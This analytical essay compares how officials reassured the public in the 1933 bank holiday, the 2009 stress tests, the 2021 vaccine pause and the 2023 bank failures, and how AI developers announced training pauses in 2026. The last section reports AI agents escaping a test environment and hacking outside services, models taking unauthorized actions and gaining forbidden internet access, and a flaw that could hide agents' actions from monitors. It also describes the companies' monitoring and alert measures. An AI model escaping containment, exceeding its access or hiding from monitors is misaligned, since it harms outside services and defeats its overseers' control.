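Pressure explains much less of what happened next. Currency in circulation fell by another $0.91 billion in the two weeks to 29 March, and only about $0.26 billion of that can have been gold. The other $0.65 billion or so must have been ordinary money, and nobody had threatened to publish the names of people who kept that at home. Banks could refuse to pay out notes to suspected hoarders, but this gave people who already had notes a reason to keep them. The threat also covered only gold withdrawn since 1 February, yet by 15 March people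 had returned more gold than they had withdrawn since the start of the year. Some owners must have had other reasons for returning it, such as relief or fear of stricter laws.

### Too many causes in twelve days

The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. (1958) thought the closure had lifted the public's mood, and two writers in 1940 compared it to a slap for someone in hysterics. The closure may therefore have helped restore confidence, as well as the speech and the guarantee, all within a very short period. The Library of Congress, in *That First Fireside Chat Was All About the Banks* (2023), dates the start of the reopening to an executive order of 10 March, so the process was under way before Roosevelt explained it.

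| March 1933 | Event | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 4 | Roosevelt's inaugural address | Trust in the new President |
| Monday 6 | All banks close | The closure itself |
| Wednesday 8 | The Federal Reserve threatens to name gold hoarders | Pressure |
| Thursday 9 | Congress passes the Emergency Banking Act | The guarantee |
| Friday 10 | An executive order begins licensing and restricts gold payments | Supervision; the end of the gold run |
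| Sunday 12 | The fireside chat | Roosevelt's manner and explanation |
| Monday 13 to Wednesday 15 | Licensed banks reopen in stages | Supervision |

The figures for currency in circulation are weekly, so they cannot separate the effects of the five events in the table that fall wholly or partly within the week of 8 to 15 March. Depositors also could not show what they thought of the Act before they heard the speech, because they could not withdraw money from a closed bank and no ordinary banking day fell between the two.

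Better dates would still not settle how to divide the credit between the speech and the Act. If the run would have resumed without the speech, and also without the Act, then both were necessary, and a historian could credit either one with the whole result.

The effect of a speech also depends on how frightened people are and on what the bank can do. The bank in the earlier example could survive withdrawals by about 33 of its 100 depositors by selling its loans. If 40 depositors mean to withdraw and a speech persuades ten of them not to, the speech saves the bank without any guarantee. If 60 mean to withdraw, persuading ten is not enough. The bank then survives only if a Reserve Bank lends against its loans, and with that lending it would have survived without the speech. Fear was very high on 3 March, and by the 13th the Reserve Banks could lend much more freely. Even where banks could have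 reopened without the speech, it may therefore have greatly reduced the amount the Reserve Banks had to lend.

### Comparing one place with another

Economists can sometimes separate causes by comparing places that differ in only one of them. If hearing Roosevelt mattered, confidence should have returned faster in towns with more radios. Nobody appears to have tested this for March 1933, but three studies come close to doing so.

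Ziebarth (2016), in *The Radio and Bank Distress in the Great Depression*, studied the years before the address. In his model, each depositor has a private impression of his bank's strength, and those with radios also hear a rough report of how many others have withdrawn. A bad report gives listeners more reason to withdraw, partly because they know that others have heard it too, so more radios should lead to more runs. Comparing counties and controlling for local economic conditions, Ziebarth found that deposits fell by 2.4 to 4.3 percentage points more between 1930 and 1933 where the share of households with a radio was 10 percentage points higher.

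He did not measure what the stations broadcast, and in his own simulations radio changed the chance of a run by only a few percentage points, too little to explain his result. Some other difference between the counties may be part of the cause. If his result is right, though, radio had helped spread the fear that Roosevelt used it to calm. A reassuring broadcast should then have helped most in the counties with the most radios, yet the gap in deposits between counties was still there in 1936. This is only slight evidence against a large effect from hearing the address, because figures so far apart in time cannot show what happened in one fortnight, and banks that stayed closed would have kept deposits low anyway.

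Pedemonte's *Fireside Chats* comes closest to measuring the effect of a speech. It examines the chat of 28 April 1935, in which Roosevelt promoted work relief and social security. Pedemonte compared bank debits (money leaving bank accounts) in about 260 cities during the month before and the month after. He compared cities within the same state and Federal Reserve district so that regional events would not distort the result. Debits rose more where more households had radios. A 15 percentage point difference in radio ownership, typical of the variation between cities, went with an extra rise of about 3.5 per cent. Newspaper circulation made no measurable difference. He takes the rise in debits as a sign that people were spending more on goods such as cars and furniture.

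Roosevelt's other chats help separate the effect of his manner from that of his message. Pedemonte found no effect from the two chats of 1934, in which Roosevelt mainly answered his critics. When he pooled three other speeches in which Roosevelt announced or promoted a measure, he found a smaller and less certain rise. Roosevelt was as good a broadcaster in 1934 as in 1935, so these results count against the idea that his voice was enough. They suggest that people respond to a speech when they learn from it about a policy that will affect them, which is closer to Silber's view than to Mitchell's.

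The comparison with 1933 is loose, however. Nobody was running on the banks in 1935, and people responded by taking money out of their bank accounts, the opposite of what Roosevelt wanted from his first chat. Pedemonte could not study that chat because the Federal Reserve's bank debit figures have a gap during the bank holiday.

The third study, by Jaremski and colleagues, compares banks that reopened early with those that reopened later. Depositors favoured the early banks, although Roosevelt had told them that a later opening was no sign of weakness. They gave more weight to the order in which the government let banks reopen than to his assurance.

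This is the best evidence that the speech had limits, but it is about how people chose between banks. Roosevelt could have convinced depositors that the reopened banks as a group were safe without convincing them that all were equally sound. Jaremski and colleagues think his assurance was "likely a necessary feature" of the recovery in confidence, though they did not test this. They criticize earlier studies, including Silber's and Dighe's, for relying on narrative accounts without testing their theories. That is a little unfair to Silber, who tested whether share prices had moved, though not why. In a later article, *Fighting "Fear Itself"* (2025), Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer still wrote that "little is known about the mechanisms" of the reopening.

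None of these studies isolates the effect of the 12 March address, but the evidence is enough to show that neither the words nor the guarantee restored confidence alone. Roosevelt's manner cannot be the whole explanation, because gold came back before he spoke and depositors ignored his reassurance about banks that opened late. But most depositors had never read about the guarantee, so it could not calm them unless somebody told them their money was safe, and Roosevelt could tell more of them at once than anyone else. Bankers understood the commitment, and he probably made it persuasive to people who did not, though nobody can say how many of them would have withdrawn their money without the address.

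A better test would compare weekly deposits in towns whose banks reopened on the same day but where radio ownership differed. Even that could underestimate the speech's effect. A depositor without a radio might have stayed calm on Monday because his neighbours, who had heard the President, were not queuing to withdraw.

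## Reassurance in the 2009 bank stress tests, the 2021 vaccine pause and the 2023 bank failures

Roosevelt had no handbook on how to speak to frightened people, but officials now have several, and much of the advice in them is about restraint. His refusal to promise that nobody would lose money was consistent with this advice, but his claim that a bank opening late was as sound as one opening on Monday was not. The 2009 bank stress tests, the 2021 vaccine pause and the 2023 bank failures allow a rough test of the advice.

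### What the guidance recommends and how good the evidence is

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches a method called Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health lists the method's six principles in *Principles of Risk Communication*: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The first item on a CDC checklist, *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, is "Don't over reassure". Officials should aim for "calm concern", admit what they do not know and explain how they will find out.

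The resemblance between the CDC's advice and that of Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, is probably not a coincidence. The CDC invited him to Atlanta to help during the anthrax attacks of late 2001, and according to Sandman (2001) the 26 recommendations he wrote there became the basis of his later work on crises. The CDC and Sandman are therefore hardly independent authorities.

Over-reassurance means telling people that a risk is smaller or better understood than the evidence shows. Sandman and Lanard (2004), in *Crisis Communication I*, argue that people who are unsure how worried to be often become more alarmed when officials sound too reassuring, and that officials lose credibility if the truth turns out to be worse. They suggest putting the comforting part in a subordinate clause, as in "although we have found only six cases, we are investigating every one". Sandman (2004),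 in *How to Reassure Without Over-Reassuring*, tells officials to over-compensate, because they will always be tempted to over-reassure.

More research supports the claim about credibility. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. If a false reassurance reduces trust three times as much as a true one increases it, an official's reassurances must be true more than three-quarters of the time for trust to grow overall. But *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013) points out that Slovic's evidence came from college students, who rated how good and bad news would affect their trust.

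Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food. They also examined whether prior beliefs could explain it, since someone who already distrusts such food may take bad news as confirmation and discount good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reported two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust mattered as well as the type of news. An authority that starts with plenty of trust may therefore keep more of it after bad news than Slovic's rule implies.

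The claim that soothing words increase alarm is harder to support. The CDC wrote that it had based the revisions in *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (2012) on the research literature, but that does not mean each piece of advice had been tested. The closest direct test may be *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), in which Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran survey experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. People who read a frank account of a vaccine's drawbacks trusted the health authorities more but were less willing to take the vaccine. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing. These results support Sandman on trust, but officials who follow his advice may persuade fewer people in the short run.

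### Publishing the weak banks' names in 2009

In May 2009, after the worst financial crisis since 1933, officials published the stress test results for each large bank by name, whereas officials in March 1933 had kept their ratings of the banks secret.

Supervisors had estimated how much the 19 largest American bank holding companies would lose in a recession deeper than forecasters expected. These companies held two thirds of the banking system's assets. Each had to show that at the end of 2010 its capital would be more than 6 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and its common equity more than 4 per cent. Common equity is the ordinary shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses first. A company with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $50 billion of common equity, facing a net loss of $25 billion, would finish with common equity of 2.5 per cent and would need another $15 billion.

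The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put the 19 companies' possible losses at about $600 billion. Nine already had enough capital. The other ten needed $185 billion more, but asset sales, changes to their capital and better earnings since the end of 2008 had covered all but $75 billion. The ten had 30 days to write a plan to raise the rest and until November to carry it out.

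Banks that could not raise the money privately could get it from the government. Four days after the results, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke said in a speech, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009), that the Treasury had made "a firm commitment" to provide it. This backing was stronger than Roosevelt's private promise to ask Congress to cover the Reserve Banks' losses, because Congress had already approved the money for bank rescues the previous autumn.

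The banks' regular supervisors certified them, so the supervisors had some interest in finding the banks healthy. More than 150 examiners and analysts from three federal agencies worked for ten weeks, while Awalt's staff had five days in 1933. They started from the banks' own loss estimates and corrected them. Two days after the results came out, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several banks had bargained their requirements down, Citigroup's from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion.

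The supervisors had published their method two weeks before the results, so outsiders could check some of the work. Loan losses in the adverse scenario came to 9.1 per cent over two years, more than in any two years since 1920. Bernanke compared this with an estimate of about 8 per cent derived from the International Monetary Fund and one of about 4.75 per cent a year from a rating agency. He also said that any loss forecast is uncertain and that the test had left out some risks, such as a bank running short of cash. The adverse scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9 per cent in 2009, which was lower than the actual figure of 9.3 per cent.

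Investors put up the money, and a statement circulated by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009) that November reported that the ten companies had added more than $77 billion of common equity. Only GMAC, formerly the finance arm of General Motors, could not raise enough privately, and it got help from a separate government programme. The Treasury closed the fund it had set up for the tests without investing any money through it, as Diamond and Dybvig's model would predict for a guarantee that people believe.

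The same statement claimed that the results had helped to increase public confidence, but the Federal Reserve was judging its own work. Economists Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tested the effect on share prices in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010). They measured how far each bank's shares moved beyond what the overall market's movement would explain. Investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would be short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls would be, and shares fell further where the shortfall was larger than expected. Investors therefore learned something new from the published figures, including about the weak banks, and no panic followed.

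This does not establish that the tests ended the crisis, because American share prices had been rising since 9 March, two months before the results. Europe's experience suggests that publishing results is not enough. Bertrand Candelon and Amadou Sy (2015) found in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* that bank shares responded very well to the American exercise of 2009 and badly to the European one of 2011. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October.

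### Ten days without the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

Regulators who pause a vaccine can report what they have found and promise to keep investigating, but they have nothing comparable to the capital the Treasury offered banks in 2009.

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes vaccines, recommended that Americans stop using Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, explained that six women had developed a rare type of blood clot, out of more than 6.8 million doses. They announced that the CDC's advisory committee would meet the next day. They also warned doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous in these cases, so the pause had a practical use beyond caution.

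The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April, after the committee of outside experts voted ten to four to recommend resuming vaccination. By then the FDA had counted 15 cases, all in women aged 18 to 59. It added a warning to the vaccine's fact sheets, called the chance of a clot "very low" and promised to keep investigating. It also expressed "confidence that this vaccine is safe and effective". Sandman would probably have put that reassurance in a subordinate clause.

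The known risk then grew. *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*, an FDA memorandum (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022), reports 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths by March 2022. The overall rate was 3.2 cases per million doses, up from 0.9 when the pause began, and the rate among women aged 30 to 49 was about eight per million. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another one. Peter Marks signed both the announcement of the pause and the memorandum.

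"Very low" was still a fair description of three in a million. The main change was that people could now easily get the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which had not shown this risk. The FDA's claim in April that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults was a judgement about conditions that month, and it would have been more accurate to say so. The warning and the promise of further monitoring did at least prepare people for a change.

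#### What the pause did to confidence

Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell sharply. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, among women aged 18 to 48 who wanted to be vaccinated, the share willing to take it dropped from 46 per cent in the week before the pause to 17 per cent in the first week of it. Lifting the pause did not quickly restore confidence. KFF, a health research organization, found no significant change in views of the vaccine's safety afterwards. Americans received 6.8 million doses in the six weeks before the pause and, from the memorandum's figures, about 7.3 million in the eighteen weeks after it, so weekly use fell by roughly two thirds. Some of that drop was due to falling demand for all the vaccines during those months.

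Researchers disagree about whether the pause also put people off the other vaccines.

The COVID States Project, a group of university researchers who ran repeated national surveys, found no sign that the pause made people less willing to be vaccinated. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that the group re-surveyed 1,143 unvaccinated people on 17 to 19 April and found their intentions stable, with a slight shift towards vaccination. *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* (2021) compared different people interviewed before and after the pause and reached the same conclusion. Vaccination did slow in late April, but the group's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributed this to the fact that most people eager for a vaccine had already had one.

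Marginal Revolution's *The Disastrous J&J Pause* (2021), a post on an economics blog, objected that vaccinations began to fall in every age group at the same time. If each group had run out of willing people, the young should have slowed down later, because they had started later. The objection is good but perhaps not decisive. Supply was overtaking demand by April, and if people of all ages had been waiting for the same appointments, the queue would have emptied for all of them at once.

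Kohler (2022), in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, estimated that the pause reduced first doses across all manufacturers by 1.2 million a week, or 11 million by mid-June, and led to perhaps 500 deaths. He modelled how vaccination would have spread without the pause, in the way economists model the spread of a new technology, and compared that with what happened. The estimate depends on the shape of his projected curve, and vaccination was near its peak in April 2021, where a small error in that shape makes a large difference.

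His estimate and the surveys are hard to reconcile. About half of American adults were still unvaccinated in mid-April, so 11 million people would be about 8 per cent of them. A change of that size should have been visible among 1,143 people interviewed twice. The damage may have come after 19 April, or people who still told interviewers they would get vaccinated may have kept putting it off.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, tracked daily hesitancy in two online surveys with about 56,000 unvaccinated respondents. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. If the pause had frightened many people, the rise should have sped up. The levelling off is weaker evidence of a recovery than it appears, because the second survey, which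 used a different questionnaire, covers most of the days after the pause.

When Salmon and colleagues described the pause to unvaccinated people and asked about its effect, 43 per cent said it made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, found a much smaller effect, with about three quarters of their 557 paid volunteers reporting no change in their intention to take those vaccines. Mishra and Dexter had asked participants what they would have thought had there been no pause, which they say exaggerates changes of mind less than asking directly about the effect. Neither sample was fully representative. In a fact-checking article, *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence*, Jacobson (2021) called the evidence mixed.

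Prior trust made more difference than anything else Salmon and colleagues measured. Among unvaccinated people who distrusted the CDC, 64 per cent said the pause made them less willing to take another vaccine, compared with 22 per cent of those who trusted the agency. About 34 per cent of respondents said the pause had increased their trust in the system for monitoring vaccine safety, while about 26 per cent said their trust had fallen. Slovic's rule would predict more losses of trust than gains. Some people evidently took the discovery of six cases in 6.8 million doses as a sign that the monitoring was working.

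Mishra and Dexter also found evidence for the advice to be precise. A CDC web page had mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. When asked to guess the number, which was six, 69 per cent of the volunteers in their more sceptical group said 100 or more. The CDC presumably meant the phrase to be calming, but giving the actual number would have calmed these volunteers more.

### "Your deposits will be there"

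President Joe Biden spoke before the banks opened on Monday 13 March 2023, ninety years and a day after Roosevelt's first fireside chat. "Americans can have confidence that the banking system is safe", he said. "Your deposits will be there when you need them."

Silicon Valley Bank had failed the previous Friday, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and Signature Bank had failed on Sunday. Federal insurance covered deposits up to $250,000, and most of the money in both banks was above that limit. That evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that they would protect every depositor at the two banks in full. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans of up to a year against government and mortgage-backed bonds, counting the bonds at face value whatever their market price. Roosevelt had described much the same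 kind of lending in 1933.

Nobody had reviewed the remaining banks, and Biden could not point to a list of sound ones as Roosevelt had. The officials vouching for the system had also supervised the banks that had just failed. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April, faulted its supervisors for not acting forcefully enough at Silicon Valley Bank.

At First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers, about two thirds of deposits were above the insurance limit. Customers had begun withdrawing money on the Friday, and they continued after the President spoke. By 15 March the bank's borrowing from the Federal Reserve had reached as much as $109 billion. On 16 March eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it as a show of confidence, and the next day its shares fell by about a third.

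| First Republic's deposits | $ billion |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2022 | 176.4 |
| 31 March 2023 | 104.5 |
| 31 March, without the large banks' $30 billion | 74.5 |

Customers had thus withdrawn about $102 billion, or 58 per cent. The outflow slowed in late March but picked up again after the bank published these figures on 24 April. Regulators closed First Republic on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan Chase, which took over all the deposits.

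No one lost any deposits at First Republic, so Biden's promise was true even there. But the bank's customers had reasons not to rely on that promise. The government had protected depositors at two named banks, and the law required a new decision for any other. On 22 March Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told senators that she had not considered insuring all deposits. A customer with $2 million in the bank could move it by phone in minutes, at almost no cost, or leave it there and depend on a decision that officials had not yet made.

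The new loans also suited First Republic poorly, because it had lent most of its money to homeowners and ordinary mortgages did not qualify as collateral. The mortgages had low fixed rates, so they lost value as interest rates rose. The bank's accounts showed a loss of nearly $20 billion on them, more than its entire equity, which left room for doubt about its solvency as well as its cash.

### Comparing the three cases

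| | 2009 stress tests | 2021 vaccine pause | 2023 bank failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Each bank's possible losses and capital needs, and the method | Number of cases, who had them, and a new warning | Terms of the rescue, but nothing new about other banks |
| Backing | Capital from money Congress had already voted | Continued monitoring | Full protection at two banks, and loans against certain bonds |
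| Who vouched for safety | The banks' regular supervisors | Two agencies, after a vote by outside experts | The President and the banks' regular supervisors |
| Could people test it? | Partly, by comparing forecasts with later losses | Hardly, with a risk of a few in a million | Only by withdrawing |

The bank cases fit the distinction between cheap talk and credible commitment reasonably well. The 2009 promise was specific and backed by money for each bank that needed it. The promise made in 2023 was broader, and its backing did not cover the customers who were most afraid. Disclosure seems to have helped in 2009 because a bank with a published shortfall also had a way to fill it. When First Republic published its deposit shortfall in April 2023, it had no way to fill it and lost more deposits.

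The effect of independent review is harder to assess. The vaccine pause had the most independent review of the three cases, and demand for the paused vaccine still collapsed. But people had two other vaccines to choose from, and switching to one was sensible whatever they thought of the reviewers. Being able to test a promise did not help much either. A First Republic customer who withdrew his money on Monday learned only that the bank could pay that day.

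Three cases cannot settle which of the four features matter, because several explanations will always fit so few outcomes. The outcomes are also hard to compare, since they involve share prices, vaccinations and bank withdrawals. And because the cases are all famous, they leave out reassurances that worked so smoothly that people forgot them, as well as those that officials decided not to give.

Comparisons within a single case are more informative, because everyone heard the same message. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner, 2024) uses records of payments between banks to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Large depositors drove the runs, and most of the banks survived by borrowing and paying higher interest on deposits. Customers of all 22 could hear Biden say their money was safe, so his words cannot explain why First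 Republic failed and most of the others did not.

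## How AI developers announced and ended pauses in 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI companies, each stopped part of their own work for safety reasons and then had to explain when and why they would resume it. An AI pause here means a deliberate halt or delay in training, testing, internal use or release of the most capable AI models. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A pause can cover just one stage of the work, and a company can halt RL on one model while it trains another.

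Both companies preferred the word "pacing", which Mills and Sabin (2026) call the "more anodyne term" in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. By that definition, one company's pause may not count as pacing, because a rival can continue and reach the same level just as soon.

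| What stopped | Announced | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models meant for release | 18 August | After two weeks, apparently before the announcement |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | 18 August | 28 August |
| Anthropic: some cyber tests and higher-risk RL | 31 August | Mostly before the announcement |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Late September | 1 October, announced on 23 October |
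| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | 30 November | January at the earliest |

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August in an unsigned post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

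According to the post, OpenAI had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It did so because of the July incident and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold.

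OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the pause as a commitment the company had put into action after the incident. The statements do not quite contradict each other, since one is about the safeguards and the other about the pause, but they give the public different ideas of why OpenAI paused.

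OpenAI set a vague condition for starting the largest run. It would first "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as people intend, but it did not say how much evidence or what kind. It was much more precise about its new alarm system. Monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider could in principle check whether OpenAI had followed that rule, but only with access to its records.

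OpenAI said in the post that it intended to involve external organizations, but it did not name an independent evaluator. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". Forlini thought the new measures were hard to judge because OpenAI had not yet published its full technical account of the attack.

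OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was candid in reporting this, since the news about the risk had got worse.

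OpenAI also offered some reassurance, saying that its tests after the July incident suggested the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But OpenAI had relied on the test environment to contain the models involved, and ran them without those safeguards. The claim is therefore a reason to worry less about the released products, but not about the research systems where the trouble started.

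### How much computing the restrictions stopped

OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored. The company's figures also show that work can easily shift to other models. In the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss.

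OpenAI does not give Astra's share of the total in words, but the three percentages imply it. If that share was *s* before the restriction, then

0.85 × 0.592*s* = 0.172(1 − *s*),

so *s* is about a quarter. The 15 per cent of the loss that other models did not make up comes to only about 2 per cent of all the computing in the analysis.

This calculation covers the restriction on Astra but not the two-week pause, because OpenAI says RL computing had already fallen sharply after 20 July, when the company temporarily shut down a service that training depended on. Equal computing also does not mean equal progress, since the researchers presumably preferred their best model. Still, a company can truthfully announce that it has paused work on its most dangerous model while doing almost as much training as before.

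### Anthropic discloses a pause that was mostly over

On 31 August Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed pauses of its own. In July it had reported three incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions during cyber tests. Mills and Sabin report that it then stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own in-house tests. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. By the time of the disclosure, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused, pending manual review or updates to the monitoring tools.

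Anthropic had earlier argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. It now told Axios that it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and said that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old work. Those criteria were a firmer condition than OpenAI's "more evidence", but they applied only to the teams' return and not to when training could resume.

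Anthropic said it would work with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, on an independent review. The review was still only a plan by the time most of the training had restarted.

### OpenAI stops again and restarts without saying so

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a second time in September, after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The pause probably began on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Press Trust of India, reporting on OpenAI's own account that month, also dated the incident to the 20th. A syndicated story on NDTV, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, gives 2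 September, probably because a zero was dropped.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Anyone who relied on the September announcement would have thought for those three weeks that training was still suspended. OpenAI may have had a good reason for some of the delay, because it had found flaws in other organizations' software and had to tell them before the public so that attackers could not exploit the flaws first. But it could have announced the restart on 1 October and published the flaws later.

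The October statement was otherwise fairly detailed. OpenAI had set its own agents to attack its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said it had repaired these weaknesses and would now train its most capable models without any internet access. It would restore access when better safeguards "justify" it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards.

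OpenAI's main reassurance, which it worded carefully, was that it had not found "a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. A reader in a hurry could take it to mean that agents had no route to the internet at all.

Outside evidence was less reassuring. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, according to *OpenAI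 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

"Not verified" means that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repairs worked, not that they failed. The review was not an inspection of the October restart, and the reports of that restart mention no outside body that approved it. However, OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and those organizations could check that information against their own records.

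### The essay that prepared for Anthropic's delay

In September, before Anthropic announced a longer delay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His two reasons were that AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misbehaving agents could do together. He also disclosed similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic, and wrote that people still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

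Amodei's plan had three steps: evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among democratic countries and their AI companies, and international agreements that included authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The evaluators would have desks, passes and access like those of employees, and could publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

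Amodei also explained why the hundreds of pages Anthropic had already published about its models were not enough: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A developer that announces the end of a pause also chooses what the announcement includes and omits.

By late November evaluators had started work at Anthropic. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the models' ability to do "well specified tasks" was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. The finding was unwelcome to a company that had called for a slower pace, so its publication is some evidence that the arrangement can produce unfavourable results. However, METR did not certify that the next model would be safe to train.

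### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei wrote that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The Associated Press reported that the decision did not follow a specific incident (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, ABC News, 2026).

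This made it different from the earlier pauses, which had all followed something going wrong. It was also the only one announced with an expected restart date. Amodei nevertheless rejected the word "pause", writing in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. He was evidently rejecting a halt to development in general, since his company's delay is a pause in the narrower sense.

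The essay described what Anthropic would do with the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on security, monitoring and alignment, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. Amodei said AI tools were finding issues on a similar scale across the industry.

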